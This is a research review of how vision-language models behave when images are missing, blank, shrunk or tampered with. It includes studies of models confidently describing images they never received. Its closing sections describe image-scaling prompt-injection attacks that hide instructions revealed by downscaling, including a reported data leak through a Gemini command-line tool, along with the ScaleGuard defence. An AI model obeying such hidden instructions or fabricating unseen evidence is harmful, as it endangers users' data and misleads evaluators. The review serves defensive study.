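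They tested it with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,280 reasoning steps from VisualProcessBench, a benchmark of annotated solutions to visual problems. Choosing the best option for each item with hindsight raised the probability of a correct verdict by 0.058 over always accepting the first one, so there was room for improvement. The router raised it by 0.001 (95 percent interval −0.007 to +0.009), and using the verifier's own confidence did no better. A second rule, which acted on the lower-scoring half of the items, appeared to raise it by 0.016, but a random score raised it by 0.018 under the same rule.

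Better training didn't solve the problem. Six routers trained directly on the measured gains, using features from the model's vision component, changed the result by between −0.003 and +0.003. Another six used the verifier's internal state after it processed the question and the reasoning step. The best of those gained 0.010, which was not statistically significant after correcting for testing six routers. The original router sent all 80 certified pairs to more reasoning, which is provably useless for them.

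A router that reads only the processed image must treat all items with the same processed image alike. Consider a screenshot with a large headline and a checkbox that has been shrunk until it is too small to read clearly. A question about the checkbox may need a sharper crop, while a question about the headline doesn't, but a router that can't read the question can't tell these cases apart. Cakiroglu and colleagues prove that such a router can gain at most the average gain from its best choice for each distinct processed image, minus the gain from the best single policy. They didn't measure this limit for their benchmark. The routers' failure suggests that the limit is small but doesn't prove that it is zero.

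The re-encoding option was also weak. It always used the central half of the image, whatever the question, and lowered the probability of a correct verdict by 0.021 on average. Of the 80 certified pairs, it improved 13, worsened 7 and left 60 unchanged. Choosing the best of ten crops with hindsight raised the probability by 0.035, but only relative to a baseline in which the verifier first wrote a critique. Writing the critique had lowered the probability by 0.070, so the best crop still left it 0.035 below that of the verifier's original, unprompted verdict.

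Systems that take the question as input have reportedly done better at a related task, deciding how much image detail a question requires. *CARES* (2025) describes a small model that takes a low-resolution image and the question, then predicts the lowest resolution sufficient to answer it. In *Look Where It Matters* (2026), Shabtay, Kimhi and colleagues trained a model to start from a low-resolution view and request sharp crops of the regions it needs. Across six benchmarks, it matched full-resolution accuracy with 36 percent of the visual tokens. These results don't contradict the null result, because both systems can go back to the original image and are designed to save computation rather than correct a verifier. They suggest, however, that the question matters when deciding whether an image is sharp enough.

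The model's confidence is a poor substitute for that check. *Resolution as a First-Class Decision* (2026) warns against taking a model's low prediction error on the expected answer as a sign that the resolution was sufficient, because the model may easily guess the answer from language alone.

### Natural images and ordinary errors

Certified pairs are rare in practice. Cakiroglu and colleagues examined 200 benchmark images and found none whose original size the processor would shrink by a whole-number factor. After resizing all 200 to 896 pixels square, they could build certified pairs from 48, but the added marks were clearly legible in only 8. In very dark or very bright areas, adding the stripes would push pixel values past black or white. JPEG compression before the image reaches the processor can also break the equality, so an evaluator has to check the digests again after decoding.

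The construction doesn't work on a model that accepts images at their native resolution, as long as the model doesn't shrink them. But Schild and de Melo (2026) point out in *Can't Find Waldo* that native-resolution models, including Pixtral and the Qwen family, still shrink or crop an image that exceeds their token budget. Cakiroglu and colleagues certified pairs on four extra processors, including Pixtral's, which halved the 2,048 × 2,048 pixel images they used.

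Screenshots can meet the whole-number condition more easily than photographs. For example, a harness that reduces a 3840 by 2160 Retina capture to 1920 by 1080 halves it exactly. An ordinary tick would still usually leave some trace in the smaller image, because it isn't made of stripes that cancel out. On Claude's standard tier, the same capture shrinks by a factor of about 2.64. Anthropic doesn't publish the resizing filter, so an outsider can't prove whether two different captures would arrive as the same data.

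The construction is related to older image-scaling attacks, which make a picture show different content after shrinking. An attacker could choose an image size that suits the construction. But the existence of certified pairs is little help in estimating how often ordinary mistakes come from lost evidence, which Cakiroglu and colleagues did not measure.

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often two open models had the evidence but failed to use it. They asked about the color, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs, then examined the models' internal data for each visual token. A trained detector counted the evidence as present if the true answer, such as "red", consistently ranked above the alternatives in the right part of the image. By this measure, the evidence was present in 84.4 percent of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0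 percent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

A detector can report evidence that isn't there, so the researchers also added noise to the objects to estimate how often this might happen. Allowing for false detections gave lower bounds of 77.5 and 61.0 percent. These bounds depend on an assumption about how the detector behaves when evidence is absent. The researchers then increased the models' attention to the relevant object, which corrected 25.2 percent of the errors where the detector had found evidence and 12 percent of the others. The difference supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, but the corrections in the second group show that the detector misses some usable evidence.

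By these figures, missing evidence explains at most 22.5 percent of LLaVA's errors and 39 percent of Qwen's, counting details lost in the vision encoder as well as in resizing. The figures come from questions about visible properties of whole objects. A shrunken checkbox or a line of small print depends on far fewer pixels, so lost detail could cause a much larger share of errors on screenshots.

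A misdescription of an image in a model's reasoning is weak evidence that the detail was lost before it reached the language model. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found a visual misreading in 42 of 44 annotated reasoning traces that ended in a wrong answer. Yet for Qwen3.5-27B, it also recovered the relevant counts from the data supplied to the language model. Training only the language model raised accuracy on one task to 68.6 percent, even though the frozen vision components passed on the same information as before.

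## Experiments that withhold the image

Researchers have asked models about images without supplying the images, and found that models can still give fluent, correct answers.

### Two hundred questions with no pictures

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) built Phantom-0, a test of 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories. Each question asks about an image, for example "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", but the request contains only text. They sent the questions through the providers' APIs, with no further instructions, to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several related models. If a question also made sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added "Answer based on the image."

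The researchers define a mirage as a description of visual content the model never received, given without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image is missing. They distinguish this from hallucination, in which a model adds false details to an input it does have. GPT-5 read each response and decided whether it mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and every response it didn't flag counted as a mirage. This rule can miss an invented description that includes a cautious "possibly", and it can count an evasive answer that describes nothing. GPT-5 was also one of the models under test, and the researchers report no comparison of its judgments with human ones.

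On average, the models confidently described the nonexistent images more than 60 percent of the time. Adding an instruction typical of evaluations, "base your statements on the visual evidence in the data," raised the rate to between 90 and 100 percent for most models. A harness that includes such an instruction in every request will still send it when the image is missing, which makes the fault harder to spot. The line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rates sharply. It had the same effect in the companies' chat apps, which otherwise detected missing images more often than the APIs did.

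The invented descriptions were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas license plate number and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle. Comparing the two answers exposes the invention, but an evaluator with a single response can't make that comparison. Other mirages were unremarkable, such as GPT-5's report of a normal chest X-ray in the standard radiology format.

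The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal findings and refusals, and heart attacks, melanoma and carcinoma were among the most common diagnoses. Each prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, so the experiment resembles an upload that failed after the software had told the model an image was attached.

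### Correct answers without images

Phantom-0 has no images to check answers against, so it can't measure accuracy. To test whether models could also answer correctly without images, Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six established benchmarks, with and without the images, using the same prompts. They divided the accuracy without images by the accuracy with images and called the result the mirage score. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy when the images were removed. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 percent, with the medical benchmarks toward the top.

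These ratios include lucky guesses. On a test of yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 80 percent with images would keep 62.5 percent of its accuracy without them by guessing at random. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the chance score from both accuracies before dividing. This lowered a small model's ratios on two benchmarks from 0.83 and 0.85 to 0.27 and 0.66. The correction also lowers the figures in the Mirage study. Without images, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level problems. It scored 47.9 percent, compared with 76.0 percent with images, so it kept 63 percent of its accuracy. After subtracting from both scores the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, it kept 45 percent.

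Asadi and colleagues also state that in every combination of model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was larger than the accuracy the images added. Counts elsewhere in the study don't support this for Gemini 3 Pro. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, it correctly answered 335 of 1,042 questions (32.1 percent) without images, and images added 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark, it scored 37.9 percent without images, and images added 39.9 points. The two sets of numbers may come from different runs. Either way, text alone produced a large part of the scores, but the claim that this part was larger in every combination is too strong.

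The study's most extreme result came from Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with three billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the held-out test questions, it scored higher than every frontier multimodal model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

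This shows that a model can infer many of ReXVQA's answers from the wording and structure of the questions. It is weaker evidence about how the frontier models got their scores, because the small model was trained on 100,000 questions of the same type, while the radiologists had to rely on the X-rays.

### A harness that drops a fifth of the images

Suppose a model scores 70 percent on a 1,000-question benchmark with the images and 55 percent without them. It keeps 79 percent of its accuracy, which is typical of the Mirage study. Now suppose that a fault in the harness silently drops a random fifth of the images. The model answers 560 of the 800 intact questions correctly and 110 of the 200 damaged ones, so the evaluator records 67 percent:

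0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 55 = 67

Nobody is likely to notice the fault. The sampling error on a 1,000-question test is about plus or minus three points, so 67 percent is an unsurprising result for a model whose true score is 70, and an evaluator testing a new model doesn't know its true score. The answers to the 200 damaged questions look like all the others, and more than half of them are correct. Yet the fault can change how models rank, because a rival with a true score of 68 percent that received all its images would now place higher.

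The score falls by the share of images dropped times the gap between accuracy with images and accuracy without them. If the harness lost half the images, the score would still be 62.5 percent. This assumes the losses are random. A harness that failed only on the largest files might drop mostly dense charts and documents, where the image matters more, and the score would fall further.

A model that reported each missing image instead of answering would score 56 percent, because its only correct answers would be the 560 on questions with intact images. The 14-point drop and the 200 missing-image reports in the transcripts would probably lead someone to find the fault. Until then, the evaluator would rank this model 11 points below one that made up answers when images were missing.

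### Telling the model to guess

Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need an image by removing the image and asking a model to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with their own method, which removes the image without changing the prompt. In the guessing condition, they told GPT-5.1 that "the image has been removed for this question" and asked for its best guess and its reasons. GPT-5.1 was less accurate in this condition on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it did better with the unchanged prompt in 23 of the 30 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

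GPT-5.1 had no image in either condition, so a score without images depends partly on how the prompt is worded. A designer who filters questions with a guessing prompt will therefore keep some questions that the model can answer from text when the prompt doesn't mention the missing image. A harness that silently drops images also leaves the prompt unchanged, so the higher of the two scores is the relevant one for estimating the effect of that fault.

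Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model reasons cautiously from the question when told to guess, but otherwise behaves as though the image exists and draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. The comparison doesn't establish this. The added sentences revealed that the image was missing, but they also asked for a guess and written reasons, and they followed a prompt that told the model to answer from the image. Some of the fall in score could come from that contradiction, or from refusals counted as wrong answers. The comparison also covers only one model, and the researchers call their account of the mechanism inferential.

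### Filtering a benchmark

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method for comparing models on questions that need the image. The evaluator runs every candidate model without images, removes each question that at least one of them answered correctly, and tests all the models with images on the rest. This removed about three-quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks. The last three columns show accuracy with images before and after filtering, in percent.

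| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

The ranking changed on the first two benchmarks, where GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three. The new gaps are about five questions on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, so either swap could be chance. GPT-5.1 lost its eight-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMMU-Pro, which is better evidence that text had contributed to the original ranking.

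B-Clean also removes many good questions. If three models chose at random among five options, at least one of them would be right on 49 percent of the questions, and the method would discard those even if they all required the image. The remaining questions may be unusual too. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 percent on the filtered MicroVQA, below the 20 percent expected from random choice, possibly because the filter left behind questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute measures or comparing them with the scores of models that took no part in the filtering.

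### A flaw in the benchmark or in the model

The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw*, a press report on the study, blames both the benchmark and the model when a model answers from text alone, and Asadi and colleagues take much the same view. One could object that only the benchmark is at fault, because a multiple-choice test rewards answering from text. Asadi and colleagues accept that models do use images and that a high score can be valid, but they argue that these benchmarks exist to measure visual understanding and that a model grounded in its input should ask for the missing image instead of answering.

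Benchmark questions that can be answered without the image are an old problem, but one that can be reduced. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) traces complaints about such questions back to 2017 and presents a benchmark on which removing the image lowers scores by 34 to 61 points even in the easiest condition. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports an even clearer separation on its 522 tasks, where GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6 percent with the pictures and other media and 6.6 percent without them. A harness that dropped a fifth of the media from that benchmark would lower the score by more than nine points, to about 44 percent.

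Even with better questions, models can still invent evidence. In one of those tasks, the model must say what process created a muddy channel and what visible evidence supports the answer. Without the picture, GPT-6 Astra named a flash flood and cited exposed roots and uprooted trees. Models also produced mirages on Phantom-0, which has no answer options to exploit and no score to gain. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a high benchmark score, but it doesn't explain why the model fails to mention that the image is missing.

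### Blank, noisy and conflicting images

A model can also receive an image with no useful content, or the wrong image. *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) tested nine open models on 1,000 questions under four conditions: the original image, a black image of the same size, random noise, and an unrelated picture containing none of the objects in the question. The last three columns give the percentage of answers in which the model invented content or claimed to see objects that weren't there.

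| Model | Accuracy with original | Black | Noise | Unrelated picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 75.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 14.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 68.1 | 14.2 | 17.6 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.5 | 40.4 | 9.4 | 9.7 |
| Pixtral-12B | 66.9 | 91.0 | 52.3 | 54.2 |
| Molmo2-4B | 71.3 | 99.4 | 79.1 | 37.1 |

The models' accuracies lie within nine points of each other, but the rates at which they invent content for black images range from 1 to 99 percent. An evaluator therefore can't predict from a benchmark score whether a model will report a blank input. A model that handles blank images well may still fail on wrong ones. Qwen3-VL-32B almost never invented content for a black image but did so for one in seven unrelated pictures. These rates may not apply to a harness that sends no image, because a model given a black image still receives visual tokens.

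Hong and Quan withdrew their original main result. Earlier versions of the paper reported that in 75.9 percent of 9,000 cases the model registered the black image and answered anyway, and that no model ever refused. Their test compared the probability of the model's own response with that of a stock refusal sentence. A model's own response is nearly always more probable than the stock sentence, even when it is a refusal, so the test mislabeled 4,299 refusals as answers. The corrected figures are 28.1 percent for answering anyway and 47.8 percent for refusing.

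The corrected results show no simple trend with model size. The small version of Qwen2.5-VL registered the black image but answered anyway in 25.5 percent of cases, and the large version did so in 40.1 percent. The newer Qwen3-VL models refused in 93 to 98 percent of cases. Asadi and colleagues, by contrast, found that some newer commercial models had higher mirage rates than their predecessors.

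In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed only part of each image in POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a picture. When they deleted a random 75 percent of the visual tokens, two smaller models lost only about 3 percent of their accuracy. The remaining tokens may have carried information from the deleted ones, because the vision encoder mixes information across patches. But when the researchers blacked out three-quarters of the picture itself, accuracy was still between 76 and 81 percent, compared with 94 to 98 percent for the full image.

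Removing the image entirely lowered accuracy to between 50 and 57 percent, close to chance. The models were therefore using the images, though a coarse impression was often enough. A POPE score would be a fairly good way to detect missing images but a poor way to detect damaged ones. Dropping a fifth of the images would lower Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 97 to about 88 percent. Offering the models an "unknown" option didn't help much, because without an image six of the seven never chose it and the seventh chose it 11 percent of the time.

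### Reading the behavior from inside the model

Because the response text is such poor evidence, researchers have examined models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally. Hong and Quan trained simple classifiers on the activations of their nine models, and the classifiers distinguished black images from real ones with at least 99 percent accuracy. The activations differed even where the models' answers gave no hint of it. In a small human study, 20 of 25 such invented answers contained no sign that the image was blank.

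In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) gave two open models real images and tested whether the activations showed that a model was ignoring its image. Nobody can observe this directly, so as a rule of thumb they counted a response as a mirage if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and as genuine if, without the image, it said it couldn't answer. They also rephrased each question four times and looked for versions of the same question that produced opposite labels, so that a classifier couldn't succeed just by recognizing the topic.

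With these matched pairs, simple classifiers using the models' main internal state were right 57 to 75 percent of the time on individual benchmarks, where chance is 50 percent. A classifier using only the response text was right 45 to 67 percent of the time. Subtracting the activations without the image from those with it raised accuracy to between 71 and 97 percent. This range somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the labels also came from comparing the two runs, and near-identical responses would tend to produce similar activations.

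Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage. The model either builds a false picture internally or ignores vision altogether and answers from the text. Their evidence is correlational, and their method requires access to the model's activations, so an outsider can't use it on a commercial model.

### Training models to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train these models. Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how much probability the model fails to give the correct answer. They derive an exact formula for the difference in loss between the best possible model that ignores images and the best one that uses them:

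loss ignoring the image − loss using it = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. If the wording of the questions nearly determines the answers, this quantity is close to zero, and training barely favors a model that uses the image over one that ignores it. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model gets no practice in declining to answer in those cases.

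The researchers added such examples by showing the model each training question with its correct image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind, and teaching it to decline in the last three cases. They tested the method on ten base models in 15 training runs. They gave an automated judge a caption of the image the model had actually been shown, and checked the judge against 420 human labels. Mirage rates on blank and wrong images fell from 45–88 percent to 3–18 percent. In an earlier attempt, Hong and Quan trained a model to prefer its answers to real images over its answers to black ones, but the rate of invented answers rose from 45.8 to 99.7 percent.

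The drawback is that the trained models sometimes decline to answer when the image is valid. This happened in 3.5 to 25 percent of cases across four runs with one model. The remaining mirages occur mostly with wrong images of the right kind. The trained models no longer produce mirages when given blank images, but they still might when given an old screenshot of the same form.

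## Experiments that change the image on the way

Software shrinks or compresses most images before they reach a model. Researchers have measured the effect by sending a model the same picture with and without this processing and asking the same question each time. Accuracy may stay the same or collapse, depending on the task, the model and how much the image was shrunk.

### Eleven changes to the same picture

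*Visual Question Answering in Mobile AI Assistants* (Vanhuynegem, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared 12 ways of preparing a picture, including leaving it unchanged. The main dataset pairs everyday pictures with 3,990 short questions, each with ten human answers. Two OpenAI models answered all the questions, while one Google model and one Anthropic model answered 500. The table gives each model's accuracy on unchanged pictures, then the change in percentage points.

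| Change to the picture | gpt-realtime-mini | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy, percent) | 75.6 | 88.3 | 86.5 | 84.1 |
| JPEG, quality 85 | −0.5 | −0.3 | +1.5 | 0.0 |
| WebP, quality 85 | −0.8 | −0.5 | +1.7 | −0.1 |
| Color removed | −6.8 | −6.2 | −4.8 | −8.7 |
| Shrunk to 100 × 100 pixels | −6.6 | −23.5 | −2.5 | −16.3 |
| Shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels | −24.5 | −41.5 | −30.5 | −34.9 |
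| Cropped to where a person looked | −3.1 | −10.2 | −4.9 | −8.5 |
| Cropped to detected objects | −8.2 | −10.4 | −5.7 | −9.1 |
| Cropped to visually prominent areas | −31.1 | −35.9 | −31.6 | −35.5 |

The other three conditions added a tiny thumbnail of the whole picture to each kind of crop.

Compression at quality 85 caused no detectable loss on any model. For JPEG on GPT-5.4, the 99 percent interval runs from −1.1 to +0.7 points, so any real loss is small. Claude's interval is wider and extends to a loss of 2.4 points. JPEG compression also roughly halved the request size without changing the token count, so a small file in a log doesn't necessarily mean the model received a poor image.

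Shrinking the pictures to 100 by 100 pixels reversed which of the two OpenAI models was more accurate. GPT-5.4 led gpt-realtime-mini by 12.7 points on the original pictures but trailed it by 4.1 on the small ones. Vanhuynegem suggests that a more capable model relies more on fine detail and so loses more accuracy without it. But Gemini was almost as accurate as GPT-5.4 on the original pictures and lost only 2.5 points on the small ones, a drop that could be due to chance.

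The number of visual tokens may be a better explanation. Under the published rules, a 100 by 100 picture fills only 16 patches on Claude or GPT-5.4. In the thesis, Gemini's token count stayed near its usual level however the image was prepared, so Gemini may have spread the small picture over many more tokens. The thesis did not test this explanation.

Claude still scored 49.1 percent when the image was 28 by 28 pixels, which takes up a single token. Vanhuynegem didn't test the model without an image, so it's unclear how much it learned from that token and how much it inferred from the question.

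Only gpt-realtime-mini was tested on the other two datasets. On 500 open-ended prompts, a judge model scored its answers 0.745 with JPEG images, 0.738 with untouched images, 0.688 with 100-pixel images, and 0.450 with crops to prominent areas. Answers based on the crops also contained many more unsupported claims. Results on 24 driving questions followed a broadly similar pattern, but 24 questions are too few to rank the techniques.

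In a repeat test, gpt-realtime-mini answered the same 50 questions ten times under each of the 12 conditions. For about 38 percent of the question-condition pairs, it was right in some runs and wrong in others. If an evaluator sends the original and a compressed copy once each and gets different answers, that is therefore weak evidence that compression caused the difference.

The main dataset's images are only about 480 by 360 pixels, which Claude and GPT-5.4 accept without shrinking. The results show that mild compression is usually harmless for everyday questions, but they are weak evidence of what happens when a provider shrinks a 4K screenshot.

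### How small a detail can be

In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) tested how large letters must be for models to read them in large images. They printed a random five-character code on a plain gray image, circled it in red to make it easy to find, and varied the size of the letters and of the image. The table gives the letter height, in pixels of the original image, at which each model read half the codes correctly.

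| Model and setting | 1024 × 768 | 4096 × 3072 | 8000 × 6000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, high-resolution tier | 4.2 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, standard limits | 4.3 | 9.9 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, "low" | 4.4 | 13.2 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, "high" (same as default) | 4.2 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, "ultra_high" | 4.2 | 5.2 | 10.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, "high" | 4.2 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
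| GPT-6.1 Sol, "auto" | 4.3 | 4 to 6 | Rejected |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

The results support Anthropic's published rules. On the largest image, the high-resolution tier keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the standard limits, so letters should have to be 1.74 times taller under those limits. The measured ratio was 1.78 for Sonnet and 1.73 for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, but it was about 1.55 for both on the 4096-pixel image. The token counts the services reported also matched the rules for every chart image they accepted.

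Shrinking doesn't fully explain why small text is harder to read in large images. Qwen's host leaves the 4096-pixel image at full size, yet letters in it had to be 9.0 pixels tall to be read, compared with 5.4 in the smallest image. A model that fails to read small text in a large image may therefore have received every pixel.

The chart also allows a rough estimate of the size at which large images reach the model, which Google's documentation leaves open. Gemini 3.8 Flash behaved as if the service had shrunk them to about 2,300 to 2,600 pixels on the long side at the default setting, and 3,100 to 3,400 at "ultra_high". If the same held for a 4K screenshot, the 16-pixel checkbox would arrive about 10 or 11 pixels wide at the default and 13 or 14 at "ultra_high". Vohra and Xu caution that their estimates may be too large, and they did not test Gemini 4.

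They then asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photographs. They sent each photograph once whole and once as an overview with up to nine tiles cut from the original. The tiles raised the accuracy of the Claude and Gemini models by 11.1 to 14.5 points.

But resizing doesn't explain all of this gain. Tiles added 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet on the 304 photographs that Claude received at full size, compared with 16.8 and 17.2 on the 297 that Anthropic's servers shrank. An enlarged view can evidently help a model use detail that it already had.

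OpenAI's default setting rejected 215 of the photographs. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 50.7 percent with those counted as wrong answers, but 79.0 percent on the photographs it received. With tiles, which avoided the rejections, it scored 83.7 percent, about the same as Sonnet.

Cropping worked well when the crop depended on the question. When the model first named the region it needed and then received that region from the original image, it scored between 2.5 points lower and 4.5 points higher than it did with the nine tiles, while using about 40 percent as many image tokens. The fixed central crop that Cakiroglu and colleagues tried lowered the chance of a correct verdict.

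Calculating the size of a detail was much less useful. Vohra and Xu wrote a check that used the services' rules to predict whether a detail 16 pixels tall would still be readable. For Claude and Gemini, it recommended sending at least 96 percent of the photographs whole, and it scored 11 to 14 points below tiling. Reading a circled code half the time is easier than answering a question about an object in a busy scene. Calculating that a checkbox arrived 10 pixels wide doesn't show that the model could tell whether it was ticked.

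How reliably the models signalled uncertainty varied by vendor. When tiles gave the right answer and the whole photograph didn't, Claude and Gemini both replied about half the time that they couldn't tell. Gemini's other answers were all confident and wrong, and made up 43 to 48 percent of these cases, compared with 5 to 9 percent for Claude. With Claude, sending tiles only after an unsure reply came within 1.4 points of always sending them. The same rule would miss many of Gemini's errors.

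### Tasks that tolerate a smaller picture

Shrinking an image heavily may not reduce accuracy when the task depends on large, distinct features. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 30 generated pictures, each with a large digit and a colored shape, at four resolution settings. The highest setting used 4.8 times as many tokens as the lowest, but accuracy was 100 percent at all four. *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (2026) found that resizing photographs did not substantially change how well Qwen3-VL models predicted people's ratings of them.

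With denser material, accuracy tends to hold steady until the image is shrunk past a threshold. *MM-OptBench* (2026) tested three models on 780 optimization problems that include images. Average accuracy was 16.1 percent at full size, 16.8 at 80 percent of the original width and height, and 15.6 at 60 percent. It fell to 11.0 at 40 percent and 2.4 at 20 percent. An evaluator who tested only the reductions to 80 and 60 percent would have concluded that size didn't matter.

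The threshold depends on the model as well as the task. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) asks models to find inconsistencies in scientific papers. When the researchers extracted the images at 72 dots per inch, accuracy fell by 20.1 points for InternVL3.5 38B and 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while one other model improved slightly. Raising the resolution from 144 to 300 dots per inch helped some models and hurt others. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), shrinking pictures to 64 by 64 pixels reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy to 8.7 percent but barely affected GPT-4.1's.

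Two image libraries may produce different pixels from the same resize, but they don't always. Cakiroglu and colleagues resized some of their specially built image pairs with both Pillow and torchvision, another Python library. In five pairs built for a bicubic filter, the two images became identical in both libraries, because the filter's weights at exactly half size need no rounding. They did not test OpenCV or TensorFlow, and they compared pixels rather than models' answers. Their result doesn't show whether switching libraries would affect a score on ordinary screenshots.

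### Pictures that change their content when shrunk

Someone can also design a picture so that shrinking it reveals different content. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) traces the idea to a 2019 study by Xiao and colleagues, who used the resizing in common image libraries to fool image classifiers and commercial cloud services. In 2020, Quiring and colleagues used signal processing to explain the weakness and proposed a defense.

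Those attacks usually aimed to make a classifier identify a different object. With multimodal models, the hidden content can be a written instruction. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrated this on several products, including Google's Gemini command-line tool, where a harmless-looking picture led the tool to leak a user's data.

Zeeshan and Satti repeatedly adjusted images in response to Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers. Their abstract reports success in 84.5 percent of attempts, compared with 32.1 percent for attacks that don't adapt. The results section doesn't support that comparison. It reports 87 and 91 successes in 100 trials for two versions of the method, and gives no results for a non-adaptive attack.

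The trials used only 20 pictures. The paper doesn't report how Gemini answered the altered pictures at full size, so the alterations themselves, rather than the shrinking, could have changed its answers. The researchers also call the alterations imperceptible based on a calculated distance, without testing whether people could see them.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, included the full-size control by counting a success only if a model reported the hidden text at 64 by 64 pixels but not at 512 by 512. Across 300 pictures and four commercial models, their method succeeded 58.75 percent of the time, compared with 41.08 percent for the best existing image generator they tried. They don't claim that people can't see the text at full size.

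The effect depended on extreme shrinking. The success rate fell to 17.7 percent at 128 pixels, 6.9 percent at 224 and 5.6 percent at 336. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published rules would reduce a 512-pixel picture to 64, so such an attack would need a harness or app that makes thumbnails. OpenAI's "low" setting shrinks a 4,096-pixel picture by the same factor of eight, but Zhao and colleagues tested only 512-pixel originals.

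Reading the hidden text rarely led a web agent to act on it. Gemini 3 Flash reported the instruction in 67.7 percent of runs, up from 37.3 percent in the baseline condition, but took a harmful action in 4.0 percent, up from 2.3. For GPT-4o, harmful actions rose from 1.7 to 3.7 percent. If each condition had 300 runs, as the size of the benchmark suggests, harmful actions increased by five runs for Gemini 3 Flash and six for GPT-4o.

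### Showing reviewers the processed image

Checking the original picture does not verify the model's input, because the smaller copy may contain text that was unreadable in the original or lack a detail that the reviewer assumes the model saw. CyberInsider's *invisible image hack tricks ai tools into leaking sensitive user data* reports that Trail of Bits recommends either always showing users a preview of what the model will see or limiting the size of uploads so that images don't have to be shrunk.

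With Claude, a harness can shrink each image to fit the published limits before sending it. Anthropic's servers then won't shrink it again, so the reviewer can look at the image that was sent. Google doesn't publish the exact sizes for Gemini, so a preview is only approximate.

The preview program can also change the picture. Many image viewers smooth a small picture when they enlarge it to fill the window, which can make letters look more or less legible than they are in the file. Showing the file at its actual size, or enlarging it by repeating pixels, avoids this.

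A preview doesn't show what the processing removed, so the reviewer needs to see the original next to it. For example, the two images in a certified pair produce identical previews. The model may also be unable to read a detail that a person can read in the preview.

Zhao and colleagues built ScaleGuard, an automatic check that compares the full-size picture with nine smaller versions and rejects it if text appears consistently in the smaller versions but not at full size. In a test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ScaleGuard reduced the attack success rate from 61.4 to 24.3 percent on 70 pictures. When the attacker adapted to the check, it reduced the rate from 42.5 to 15.0 percent on 40 pictures. Compressing, blurring or masking the pictures made almost no difference.

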